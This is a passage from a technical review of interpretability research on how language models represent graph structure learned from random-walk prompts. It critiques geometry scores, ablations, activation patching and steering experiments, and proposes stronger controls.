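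This doesn't mean their main findings are chance results. Park and colleagues' grid cosines, for example, imply an overlap of at least 0.91, which random labels would almost never produce. The missing baselines matter more for weaker scores and for explaining what produced the geometry. Neighbour mixing is the strongest baseline in the table because it produces a grid even from random vectors.

### A worked report

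The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher runs walks on the 4×4 grid with 50 random word assignments, scores the normalised energy at all 32 layers, and finds the lowest average at layer 24. A full report would contain:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Normalised energy at layer 24, mean over 50 assignments | 2.15 |
| Standard deviation over assignments | 0.20 |
| Chance level | 3.20 |
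| Best possible value | 0.586 |
| Fraction of the way from chance to best | 40% |
| Permutation $p$-value | 0.0001 |
| Same score for shuffled walks | 3.00 |
| Variance of the node vectors, as a share of their mean squared length before centring | 12% |

To compute the $p$-value, the researcher runs 9,999 rounds. Each round shuffles the words in every assignment among positions of the same kind, keeping corner words at corners, for example. It then averages the scores over assignments at each layer and keeps the lowest average. No round gives an average as low as 2.15. The standard error of the mean is 0.20/√50, or 0.03, so the result does not depend on a few unusual assignments. The shuffled walks score 8% of the way from chance to best even though they contain no adjacency information, so about 32 of the 40 percentage points can be attributed to word order.

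## Why a low score need not mean a spectral mechanism

A researcher who finds low energy on a concept graph may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that neighbouring concepts have node vectors that lie nearer together than chance. A stronger claim is that the node vectors reproduce the graph's spectral layout, with most of their variance on the low eigenvectors. The strongest is that a process favouring the low eigenvectors produced the arrangement. A permutation test can establish the first claim and variance shares can establish the second, but neither identifies the process.

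### Close neighbours without the spectral layout

Suppose 16 words form a line, and each word is represented by a single coordinate, its position from 1 to 16. Each of the 15 edges has length 1, and the squared distances from the mean add up to 340, so the normalised energy is 15/340, or 0.044. The lowest possible value on this graph is 0.038, reached by the slowest-varying eigenvector, which is half a cosine wave. The value expected by chance is 2, so the evenly spaced words are 99.7% of the way from chance to the best possible score. Their coordinates also have a correlation of 0.993 with that eigenvector.

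The two arrangements still differ in spacing. The eigenvector puts neighbouring words a fifth as far apart at the ends as in the middle, while the numbered line spaces them equally. Energy and overlap are nearly the same for both, so detecting the difference requires comparing the gaps directly.

Quite different processes could produce the two arrangements. A network that stored each word's position as a number would produce the even line without using the graph's edges. From its near-perfect score, a reader could correctly conclude that neighbouring words are close together and get their layout roughly right, but would be wrong to infer a spectral mechanism.

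### The energy-minimisation hypothesis

Park and colleagues propose a mechanism in which the model minimises energy internally to find the graph's structure. They compare this with earlier proposals that networks learn from a prompt by carrying out a hidden optimisation. But their formal hypothesis is only that, at a given layer, the Dirichlet energy of the node vectors decays as the context grows. This is a much weaker claim, because any process that brings neighbours together or shrinks all the vectors satisfies it.

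The theorem shows that minimising the energy produces the spectral layout, but not that a spectral layout must come from minimisation. The timing doesn't establish a spectral mechanism either. Energy reaches its minimum shortly before accuracy climbs, but a process that copies information about neighbours into each word's representation from the start would also lower the energy before the model could predict well.

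Park and colleagues tested one simple alternative, that the model copies neighbours it has already seen. They modelled a perfect copier, which is always right about a word that has appeared before and always wrong otherwise. If each token is a random draw from $n$ words, the copier's expected accuracy after $l$ tokens is $1 - (1 - 1/n)^l$. After 100 tokens this is 98% for a 25-word grid and 87% for a 50-word ring. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then more steeply, which didn't fit this curve or the one for a copier that must see a word twice. On hexagonal lattices of 48 to 286 words, the model was generally less accurate than both copiers.

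This rules out a perfect copier, but not an imperfect one that becomes more reliable the more often a pair has appeared. The finding that the steep rise starts later on larger grids doesn't rule it out either, because larger grids also have more pairs to copy. A 4×4 grid has 48 ordered pairs of neighbours, and a 10×10 grid has 360.

### Removing attention heads

The post in ICLR Blogposts argues that the induction circuit, a well-known but imperfect copying mechanism, solves the task. The circuit uses two types of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about the preceding word into the current word's vector. An induction head then uses this information to find places where the current word occurred before, and attends to the word that followed. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier in the prompt, the circuit predicts "bird" at the next "apple". In a random walk the word that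 followed is always a neighbour, so the prediction is always valid.

The post looked for these heads in Llama-3.1-8B using sequences of 32 random tokens repeated once. It ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they attended to the preceding token or to the token after the earlier copy of the current token, and set the output of the top-ranked heads to zero during 16 walks on the 4×4 grid. The random-head control excluded the top 32 heads of both types.

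| Heads removed | Accuracy on the grid | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still present |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

Removing induction heads eliminated most of the model's accuracy but left the grid in place, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. Removing previous-token heads damaged both the accuracy and the grid. This could be because the grid is a byproduct of heads that the induction circuit also relies on, or because the model needs the grid to predict well. Distinguishing these explanations would require removing the grid without changing the heads.

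The post also shows the geometry only in pictures. It reports no energy or overlap after either ablation, so the geometry could be "still present" but substantially weaker. According to the abstract published by ICLR Blogposts, induction circuits can fully explain performance, while the geometry "may be a byproduct" of those circuits.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* independently supports one part of this explanation. The paper traced the circuit in a two-layer network by replacing the vector on one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the prediction changed. It found an induction circuit, and after the first layer each position carried information about both the current and previous states. Much of that information passed through the network's first feed-forward block, though, so it was not a plain copy of the previous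 vector.

### What one round of neighbour mixing does to the scores

To show that previous-token heads could produce the grid, the post in ICLR Blogposts relies on the toy model that made a grid out of random vectors. It starts with a random 4,096-dimensional vector $e_i$ for each word $i$ and applies one round of neighbour mixing,

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal N(i)} e_j,$$

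where $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$. This imitates averaging over many occurrences of a word, each of which has picked up information from whichever neighbour came before it.

The 16-node ring shows what this does to the scores. On the ring, mixing multiplies the part of the node vectors that follows an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $2 - \lambda/2$. The one-cycle waves grow by a factor of 1.92, the two-cycle waves by 1.71, and the alternating pattern, with eigenvalue 4, disappears. Random vectors in many dimensions start with equal variance on every pattern, so after mixing the variance is proportional to the square of each factor:

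| Cycles around the ring | Share of variance after mixing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 5 to 8 | 5% |

One averaging step, with no search and no objective, lowers the normalised energy from 2.13 to 0.80, about two thirds of the way from chance to best. The top two principal components are the one-cycle waves, and in 4,096 dimensions the subspace overlap is about 0.99. The low plane holds only 37% of the variance, which indicates that the layout is only partly spectral. On the 4×4 grid, the same step gives an energy of 1.82, 53% of the way from chance to best, and puts 36% of the variance on the low plane.

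The distances show more clearly that one round of mixing brings neighbours together without placing distant words in the right order. Neighbours on the ring end up 1 unit apart, words two steps apart end up 1.58 units apart, and all words three or more steps apart end up 1.73 units apart. The correlation between distance and hop count is 0.68, compared with 0.975 for a perfect circle.

Weaker mixing may be enough to explain some published scores. If each word receives 0.3 times the average of its neighbours, the degree-weighted energy on the ring is 0.79, and at 0.25 times it is 0.84. Kowalyshyn and colleagues reported similar values, 0.785 and 0.828. If their values are for the ring, a small amount of copying from the previous word would produce them. This doesn't show that copying did produce them, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues have separate evidence from patching that copying is not the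 model's only mechanism.

The toy model depends heavily on the assumption that the neighbour's vector is added in the same directions as the word's own. A real attention head multiplies the vector it copies by a low-rank matrix, and the post acknowledges that a single head can't leave the vector unchanged. If the heads instead wrote the neighbour's information at full strength into directions unrelated to the original vectors, two words joined by an edge would share nothing new, because on a ring they have no neighbours in common. Words two steps apart share a neighbour, so they would become the closest pairs. The energy would be 2.18, slightly worse than chance.

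Mixing can explain the grid only if previous-token heads (or later layers acting on their output) write at least partly in the directions that already distinguish the words. The post's plots give some evidence of this, since "math" after "plane" lay between the averages for the two words. A stronger check would be to measure how much of each word's vector remains after multiplication by the heads' matrices.

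### Averaging repeated over layers

Yang and colleagues give a fuller account in which averaging happens at every layer. They assume that each layer's attention combines attention to earlier occurrences of the same word, to earlier occurrences of its neighbours, to all words, and to the first token. In a long context, the last two add nearly the same vector to every word, so centring removes their effect. The rest is an average of the word's own vector and its neighbours' vectors.

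Let $\rho_A$ be the weight on the same word and $\rho_B$ the weight on its neighbours. With the residual stream included, which Yang and colleagues treat in an appendix, one layer multiplies the pattern with $k$ cycles around the ring by

$$g_k = 1 + \rho_A + \rho_B \cos(2\pi k/16).$$

Suppose both weights are 0.3 at every layer. The one-cycle waves then grow by a factor of 1.577 per layer, and the two-cycle waves by 1.512. This 4% difference compounds with depth. Starting from random vectors, after 32 layers the one-cycle waves hold 94% of the variance and the normalised energy is 0.18, close to the minimum of 0.152. Each layer acts as a weak low-pass filter, which damps fast-changing patterns relative to slow ones, and the effect becomes strong over many layers.

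On this account, energy falls because of the averaging. Yang and colleagues reject minimisation as the cause because it doesn't explain why a model would minimise energy, and because the energy doesn't reach zero even though zero-energy arrangements are easy to find. Repeated averaging explains why the energy falls without reaching zero, and their layer-by-layer measurements of the energy on individual eigenvectors support this explanation.

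The theory depends on its assumptions about attention. Yang and colleagues assume the four types instead of deriving them from training, and they list that derivation as a next step. In Llama-3.1-8B, over 72% of attention weight fitted their assumptions, but that share includes attention to the first token, which carries no information about the graph. Attention spread evenly over a long walk on the 4×4 grid would already put about a quarter of its weight on the same word and its neighbours. The theory also requires that the layers' feed-forward blocks not amplify fast patterns much more than slow ones.

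The theorem ranks patterns by the absolute value of their eigenvalue in the neighbour-averaging matrix. On a grid, or a ring with an even number of nodes, the alternating pattern has eigenvalue −1, which ties with the constant pattern in absolute value. Taken literally, the theorem would then keep a pattern that puts neighbours on opposite sides. This problem disappears if each word keeps enough of its own vector, as it had to in the toy model for averaging to bring neighbours together. In the example above, the alternating pattern has the smallest factor, 1.0.

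The ablations in ICLR Blogposts don't fit the theory well. Yang and colleagues describe attention to neighbours as a generalisation of induction heads, which attend to words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word. If such heads did most of the averaging, removing the top 32 should have damaged the grid, but it apparently didn't. Previous-token heads also attend only to neighbours, so they may do most of the averaging instead, but they don't spread their attention over earlier occurrences as the theory requires.

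Park and colleagues' scrambled weekdays suggest another limit. If the prompt's ring again joins each day to the day two later, averaging shrinks the calendar circle more than the prompt's own circle, because the calendar circle varies faster around that ring. Say the calendar circle starts with 80% of the variance, and the prompt's circle and the one remaining pair of patterns have 10% each. One full round of averaging leaves the calendar circle with 65% and the prompt's circle with 35%. The calendar circle then appears in components one and two and the prompt's circle in components three and four, as Park and colleagues found at layer 21. A second round would give the prompt's circle 70% and move it into the first two components. Averaging in the real model must therefore be weak for these words, or other parts of the network must keep restoring the calendar circle.

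### What the accounts disagree about

Neighbour mixing is itself a mild low-pass filter. The toy model multiplies patterns that vary slowly across the graph by more than fast ones, as does each layer in Yang and colleagues' theory. Both favour the low eigenvectors because averaging over neighbours always does, provided each word keeps its own vector. The dispute is therefore not between spectral and non-spectral processes. Neither process involves the model computing eigenvectors or searching for the graph.

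The hypotheses differ on how many rounds of averaging occur, which heads do the averaging, and whether the model's predictions depend on the result. Only the energy-minimisation hypothesis adds that the model is in some sense trying to find the structure, and none of the three scores is evidence for or against that.

ICLR Blogposts acknowledges that a single fixed round of mixing can't fully explain the grid. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, so if mixing alone produced the grid, it should appear early. Yet Park and colleagues' grid was still becoming clearer after 400 tokens, long after their 50-token window had filled, so averaging over more occurrences can't be the reason. Something in the activations must change, perhaps a fall in the variance of each word's occurrences, a fading of the words' ordinary meanings or stronger mixing. The post suggests that Yang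 and colleagues' theory may explain this more completely. It also limits its conclusions to the 4×4 grid, where recalling pairs of words is enough to solve the task.

### Removing the plane that holds the grid

Ransome tried the missing intervention, removing the geometry while leaving the heads intact. He took the top two principal components from each of 10 walks over one arrangement of words, found three directions that captured 93.3% of the variation among those components, and deleted the three directions from the activations. Over ten 1,500-token prompts, the probability on valid next words fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Deleting three random directions left it at 89.7%.

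Ransome then combined deleting the directions with removing what he calls copy heads. These are evidently the previous-token heads, although he misreports the ICLR Blogposts result as saying that removing induction heads destroys the geometry. With the top two heads removed, deleting the directions lowered accuracy further, and the two losses appeared additive. With the top 32 removed, accuracy was 28%, and deleting the directions as well lowered it to 20%, where chance is 18.8%. He concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the copy heads contribute to performance, not a mere side effect.

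The result is good evidence that the deleted directions matter, but weaker evidence that the map does, because the directions also help to tell the words apart. In the toy model, each principal direction is a weighted sum of the word vectors, with weights set by the words' positions. Deleting it removes part of every word's identity, which an induction head needs to find earlier occurrences. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain less than 0.1% of a typical vector's squared length, so deleting them is a weak control. A fairer control would delete an equal share of the variance from directions unrelated to the grid.

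The additive losses are also inconclusive. After two heads are removed, many others still copy the previous word, so the deletion can still disrupt some mixing. With 32 heads removed, the model is already so close to chance that a further loss of 8 points is hard to interpret.

The toy model does explain another of Ransome's findings, that the plane moved when the same words took new positions. New positions change the weights on the word vectors, and if those vectors were otherwise unrelated, the new plane would overlap the old one by only about 0.13 on average. The finding counts against a fixed map stored in one part of activation space, but it doesn't show how many rounds of averaging took place, because repeated averaging predicts the same movement.

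### A spectral bias in training

A spectral mechanism is easier to demonstrate when researchers can observe the geometry as it forms. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* studies networks that learn a graph's edges in their weights during training, whereas in graph tracing the weights never change. Its simplest case is a version of Node2Vec that trains on edges alone and scores a possible next node by the inner product of two learned vectors.

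Earlier explanations of why such models use low eigenvectors relied on some pressure toward simplicity, such as vectors with few dimensions, a penalty on large weights, or training on longer paths. The paper's experiments removed all of these. The vectors had 100 dimensions, many more than the small graphs had nodes, yet the model learned essentially two-dimensional arrangements for a ring and a grid.

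The paper also tracked the size of the learned vectors' components along each eigenvector during training. The components along the low eigenvectors (which the paper calls the top ones because it orders them the other way) settled at a stable size, while the others shrank towards zero. A second matrix determines how the vectors change at each step. That matrix gradually lost its effect on the low eigenvectors, so by the end the vectors consisted only of patterns that it no longer changed, and they stopped changing. The paper gives a partial proof and leaves open when this happens in general.

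These measurements follow the process itself, so they can support a claim about mechanism, which a final score cannot. But the evidence covers a very simple network. Node2Vec with shared input and output vectors has no separate place to store each edge, whereas a Transformer does. On one tiny graph, wide models with such a place stored the edges individually after two training steps and needed about 100 to form the geometry. The paper also rules out some easy explanations for why the geometry forms anyway, including the idea that it is much more compact than a list of edges, since on sparse graphs the list is at most twice as complex as the geometry.

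The same paper shows that a network can store a graph and still have a high energy, so a high energy is also inconclusive about mechanism. In deeper models, and in those with separate input and output vectors, some leading directions zigzag, placing adjacent nodes far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. These directions help the model avoid predicting that a node follows itself, and they usually vanished when the researchers added an edge from each node to itself. If half the variance of the 16-node ring lay on the one-cycle waves and half on the alternating pattern, the energy would be 2.08, almost exactly chance, although the ring would be plainly visible in two of the components.

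### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Some of the evidence fits every account. In Yang and colleagues' walks with 1% random jumps, the model stopped predicting invalid steps once the context was long enough. Yang and colleagues see this as support for a bias towards slow patterns. But from an inner word of the grid, a step to a given neighbour is about 400 times as common as a jump to a given non-neighbour. A circuit that copies the most frequent successor would therefore also ignore the jumps.

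The predictions below are for the 16-node ring. The column for repeated averaging uses the illustrative weights of 0.3.

| Observation | One round of neighbour mixing | Averaging at all 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the two lowest eigenvectors | 37% | 94% |
| Normalised energy | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Distances between words three or more steps apart | All equal | Rise towards the opposite side |
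| Energy once the window is full | Constant | Falls towards a floor |
| Effect of removing induction heads | None | Weaker geometry, if they do the averaging |

The energy-minimisation hypothesis has no column because it predicts only that the energy falls with context. It could be tested against the others only if it also specified how far the energy falls and what keeps the vectors apart.

Real activations will probably fall between the two columns, so the variance shares at successive layers would be more informative than a single late-layer score. Computing these shares before and after the head ablations would give a quantitative comparison in place of the PCA plots.

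Park and colleagues' ring prompts allow another test that needs no intervention. They consist of random pairs of neighbours, so the second word of each pair follows a neighbour. If no separators divide the pairs, the first word follows an unrelated word from the previous pair, and a researcher could compute one set of node vectors from first words and another from second words. If previous-token mixing alone produces the geometry, the second words should form a ring with an energy near 0.80, and the first words should score at chance, because averaging over unrelated preceding words adds the same vector to every word. If attention to all earlier occurrences of a word's neighbours produces the geometry, both sets should form a ring. Pooling the two sets, as the usual analysis does, would give an energy of about 1.27 under mixing alone, with 27% of the variance on the low plane and an overlap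 still above 0.95.

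## Testing whether the model uses the structure

A network could have a perfect ring in its activations and never use it. Dirichlet energy, subspace overlap and distance-matrix correlation depend only on the node vectors, but the model's next word also depends on what later layers do with those vectors. If we edited the layers after layer 26 to ignore the plane holding the ring, all three scores at layer 26 would stay the same, while the predictions might change completely. The scores therefore can't show whether the original layers use the ring.

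The scores are also computed from node vectors, each averaged over many occurrences of a word, whereas the model predicts from the vector at the last position of the prompt. A map spread over earlier positions can affect the prediction only if attention brings information from it to the last position.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and inert if it plays none. A representation is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it. To tell which term applies, researchers can change the vectors and see whether the predictions change accordingly, or give the model a task it can't solve without the graph.

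### Moving a word to another node

Park and colleagues tried to move the last word of the prompt to a different place on the graph. They took the activation of that word, say "apple", and replaced its values on the top two principal components with those of another word, say "sand". They computed the new values from the average activation of "sand" over the most recent 200 tokens. They left the rest of the vector unchanged and checked whether the model now predicted a neighbour of "sand". They did this in 1,000 random contexts, moving the last word to every other node in each.

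The table shows how often the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the target word, a measure called Hit@1.

| Change to the last word's activation | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Random vector | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Two components set to the target's values | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Three components set to the target's values | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

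The two control rows give the hit rate without a meaningful move. Some hits occur anyway because some neighbours of the original word are also neighbours of the target. Changing two or three of the 4,096 PCA coordinates raises the rate several-fold on every graph, so these directions clearly affect the predictions. Park and colleagues describe the test as preliminary and conclude that the components have some causal role but don't fully explain the model's predictions.

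On the grid, the total probability on the target's neighbours was 0.16 with no change, 0.55 with two components changed and 0.65 with three. In the reproduction by ICLR Blogposts, the model put about 0.90 on the neighbours of the actual last word. If 0.90 is also the maximum here, changing two components produces about half of the possible increase and changing three produces about two thirds.

(For the hexagonal lattice, the published probabilities after the move are 0.69 and 0.82, but these columns appear to be swapped with Hit@3, the rate at which any of the top three predictions is valid. A word on this lattice has at most three neighbours, so if Hit@3 were really 0.32, the average probability on valid words couldn't exceed 0.66.)

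The experiment, like Ransome's deletion of the grid plane, doesn't show whether later layers read the word's location or its identity. In the toy model of neighbour mixing, one round of mixing on a 10-node ring of unrelated word vectors gives each node its own word's vector with weight 1 and its two neighbours' vectors with weight 0.5. Moving "apple" to the opposite side of the ring, where "sand" is, by changing only the top two components lowers the weight of "apple" from 1 to 0.28 and raises the weight of "sand" from 0 to 0.72. An induction head that attends to earlier occurrences of the current word would then mostly attend to "sand" and copy the words that followed it. The predictions would move to the neighbours of "sand" even though no part of the model had used the ring as a map.

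The toy model may also explain why two components only partly work. Neighbours on a 10-node ring are 36° apart, and the cosine of 36° is 0.81, so the move adds the words next to "sand" with 81% of the weight it gives "sand" itself. A copying circuit would therefore also retrieve some successors of the wrong words. A third component could make the target more distinct.

The random vector is as weak a control here as Ransome's random directions were. A better control would set the last word's values to those of "sand" on two components that carry a similar amount of variance but don't follow the graph. This should work about as well as moving the word along the graph if identity matters, but have much less effect if location matters.

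### Swapping activations between a ring and a grid

Kowalyshyn and colleagues copied whole activations from one run of Llama-3.1-8B into another, a method called activation patching. They made 200 pairs of 1,400-token prompts, each pairing a walk on the grid with a walk on the ring that ended on the same word. They generated each walk starting from that word and then reversed it, which gives a valid walk because the edges have no direction.

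When the grid prompt was the donor and the ring prompt was the recipient, the researchers ran the donor and saved its vector at the last position after a chosen layer. They then ran the recipient, replaced its vector at the same place with the saved one, and ran the remaining layers. They measured the average logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) of the word's grid neighbours minus the average logit of its ring neighbours. An effect of 0 means that the patched run favours the ring as much as the unpatched recipient did, and 1 means that it favours the grid as much as the donor did.

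| Layer | Effect | Contrast for held-out edges |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The effect at layer 30 is close to 1, which the method nearly guarantees. The model computes its prediction from the last position's final vector, so swapping that vector after the final layer, layer 31, would always give an effect of exactly 1. With only one layer left after layer 30, the vector probably already contains the donor's prediction, and copying it moves the prediction whether or not the model ever represented a grid.

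The effect at layer 16 is more informative, because the remaining half of the network can still attend to the ring walk. Both prompts end on the same word, so the swapped vector must contain information about the context. That could be a representation of the grid or a set of successors that induction heads had already copied from the donor's prompt. If such heads are spread over many layers, the effect would rise gradually with depth, as it does here. Late-layer swaps therefore can't distinguish stored structure from a prediction that the model has already partly made.

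### What the held-out edges were held out of

Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to rule out copying by separately scoring "held-out" edges, which join the last word to one of its neighbours in the donor's graph but don't occur in the recipient's prompt. The contrast for these edges became positive by layer 26. They take this as evidence that the patched activations support predictions that could not have come from the recipient's prompt.

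The recipient's prompt doesn't contain these edges, but the donor's prompt does. A 1,400-token walk takes each of the grid's 48 possible steps about 29 times, so an induction circuit could have copied the successor from the donor's prompt into the vector before the swap.

The held-out edges also seem to be nearly the same as the edges in the main measure. A ring walk of this length almost certainly crosses every ring edge and can never cross an edge that exists only on the grid. The held-out set should therefore contain every pair of grid neighbours that aren't also ring neighbours, which is about 87% of all grid neighbour pairs if the researchers placed the words independently on the two graphs.

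The published numbers fit this reading. A straight line through the results for layers 16 and 30 predicts a held-out contrast of 0.43 at layer 26, where the effect is 0.860. The reported contrast is 0.49. On the same line, the contrast is about −10 with no patching and +2 with complete patching, so it crosses zero only when the effect reaches about 0.82. Kowalyshyn and colleagues describe the held-out effect as delayed and suggest that local transitions therefore still matter. The delay may simply reflect the different starting and ending points of the scale, but three layers are not enough to be sure.

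A stricter version would use donor prompts whose walks never crossed the edge being scored. The donor's vector could then favour the neighbour across that edge only if the model had inferred the edge from the rest of the grid.

### Steering with a single vector

In a second experiment, Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged the activations at the last position separately over 1,000 grid prompts and 1,000 ring prompts, then took the difference between the two averages. They added multiples of this difference to the activations of new ring prompts at layers 20 to 28 and measured the same normalised effect on 500 pairs.

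| Multiple added | Grid-minus-ring vector | Random vector of equal length | Vector from shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.192 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
| 5 | 0.449 | 0.019 | −0.006 |

The effect is consistent and reverses with the sign of the vector, and the controls stay near zero. But at its natural size, which is the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, the vector moves the preference only 9% of the way. The headline figure of 0.449 comes from adding five times that difference. The shuffled-label control is also weak. Shuffling puts a mixture of ring and grid prompts in each group, so the two averages are nearly equal and the vector between them is very short. The researchers describe matching the length only for the random vector.

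Steering has an advantage over swapping because the same vector goes into every prompt, so it can't contain the particular neighbours of the last word. The vector may carry a general signal that favours the grid over the ring, in which case later layers would have to work out which words that implies. Alternatively, it may raise the logits of words that are common in grid walks, such as the words at the inner nodes. Testing the vector on prompts with new word assignments would distinguish these explanations. Kowalyshyn and colleagues report that this vector influenced the overall preference much more easily than the held-out edges, which suggests that it carries little information about individual edges.

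### How well a model can do without a map

Accuracy on graph tracing doesn't show that the model uses the structure either, because a model can score well without learning any edges. A walk on an undirected graph can always step back, so the word before the current one is always a valid next word. If the prompt ends "apple bird", "apple" is a correct prediction. A model that always predicted the second-to-last word would get a perfect score from the second token onwards. To control for this, a researcher could exclude that word and measure how the remaining probability divides between the current word's other neighbours and its non-neighbours.

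Llama's accuracy didn't follow the memorisation baseline of Park and colleagues, but that baseline doesn't include this strategy. It assumes each token is a random draw, which is reasonable for their ring prompts of random pairs but less so for walks. On a 4×4 grid, a third of the words in a walk match the word two positions earlier, compared with 1/16 for random draws. Copying therefore becomes possible much earlier in a walk than the baseline implies.

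*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) avoids the formula by counting transitions in the actual walks. The paper tests models of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. At each context length, it calculates the fraction of positions where at least one transition from the current word has already appeared in the prompt, and the fraction where at least two have. According to the paper, these curves mark when copying becomes possible and are not upper limits on what a model can learn about the graph. A model could exceed them by inferring the grid, but also by predicting a step back to the previous word.

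Copying could also produce differences between graphs that researchers attribute to reasoning about structure. Kowalyshyn and colleagues found that accuracy rose faster on the ring than on the grid, and they attribute this to a preference for simpler graphs, since the ring has fewer edges and takes fewer bits to describe. They argue that induction heads would treat both graphs alike. But a random walk immediately steps back half the time on the ring and a third of the time on the grid, so on the ring it returns sooner to words whose successors the prompt has already shown. A model that only copied would therefore also improve faster on the ring.

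A behavioural test for a map needs pairs of neighbours that have not yet appeared next to each other in the prompt. Such pairs are common in short prompts. For example, after a walk has left an inner word of the grid three times, there is a 42% chance that it has not yet gone to a given neighbour. A researcher could compare the model's probabilities for an unseen neighbour and an unseen word three steps away. The three-step word is a fair comparison because a walk on the grid alternates between two sets of cells, and both candidates belong to the set that comes next. A model that has inferred the grid should give the neighbour a higher probability, while a model that only copies should not. The test works only in short prompts, because in longer ones a missing transition is good evidence that the edge doesn't exist.

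### Predicting the next word after a delay

Researchers have used tasks beyond adjacent pairs for similar reasons. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) notes that a network can answer questions about adjacent pairs by matching and copying, without learning the relation that orders all the items. It found previous-token heads in the first layer of a small transformer and induction heads in the second. The induction heads formed just as the error suddenly dropped.

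Lepori and colleagues tested whether models could use what they had learned from a walk after a short delay. In one format, the walk formed the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message with an instruction to predict the next word, and several formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer. Over 1,000 word assignments per condition, the models reliably predicted a valid word in the first format but struggled in the second.

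Yet the geometry scores were about equal in the two formats, if anything slightly better in the second. This is the clearest demonstration that the scores don't measure whether the model uses the structure. Extending the prompts to 1,500 tokens didn't help.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert, but the copying account predicts the same failure. When the model continues the walk, the last token is the current word, and an induction head can search for its earlier occurrences. When formatting tokens come last, the search starts from a token that never appeared in the walk, so the model must first retrieve the current word. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the geometry while continuing the walk.

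### Learning a rule over the graph

In their second task, Lepori and colleagues showed the model the walk, then worked examples of a hidden rule, and asked it to apply the rule to a new word. On a grid, the one-step rule maps each word to the word directly below it, and the two-step rule maps it to the word two rows below. They also tried a rule on the 5×5 grid that moves two rows down and one column across. Most prompts had 10 examples. The two-step rule on the 4×4 grid had six, because only eight words have a word two rows below them.

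A model can take a shortcut on the one-step rule because the answer always appears next to the query word in the walk. Lepori and colleagues calculated that guessing a random neighbour would be right 33% of the time on the 4×4 grid, 31% on the 5×5 grid, 53% on the 16-word line and 52% on the 25-word line. This shortcut doesn't work for the two-step rule because the query word and the answer are never adjacent in the walk.

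On the 4×4 grid, the two-step rule allows a different shortcut. The inputs are the eight words in the top two rows and the outputs are the eight words in the bottom two, so no word appears twice. Six examples and the query use up 13 of the 16 words. A model that used only the fact that words don't repeat could pick one of the remaining three and be right a third of the time.

The open-weight models did poorly throughout. Their best results, about 40% on the 4×4 grid for both rules, were only slightly better than the shortcuts. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule from examples when they had the layout. The failure must lie in inferring the layout from the walk or in using it afterwards. A prompt with three complete rounds of walk and examples on the same grid didn't fix the problem.

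These failures count against describing the geometry as a world model, if that means something the model can use to answer new questions. The geometry may still play a role in continuing a walk.

### Reasoning models

Lepori and colleagues also gave the rule task to four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Some did much better than the open-weight models on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids, even with walks of 1,500 tokens. With the coordinates in the prompt, both Gemini models scored close to 100%. These results may not hold for newer models.

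The Gemini models could often say that a walk came from a 4×4 or 5×5 grid, but the grading accepted any answer that mentioned the right grid, without checking where the model placed the words. Recognising the kind of graph is easier than locating 16 words on it, and the rules require the locations. The models did better, though not perfectly, when told the grid's size and that the examples mapped positions to positions.

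A reasoning model could get a perfect score without using the geometry of its activations, by listing each word's neighbours in its written reasoning and working out the layout from the list. When Lepori and colleagues limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning, the minimum allowed, its accuracy often fell. Turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised accuracy considerably, especially for next-word prediction on lines. They speculate that Flash then had to rely on its internal representations, which may have been more reliable than its written reasoning. But next-word prediction is also the task that copying solves best, so the improvement could equally come from an induction circuit. These models' activations aren't public, so outside researchers can't run the interventions that might decide between these explanations.
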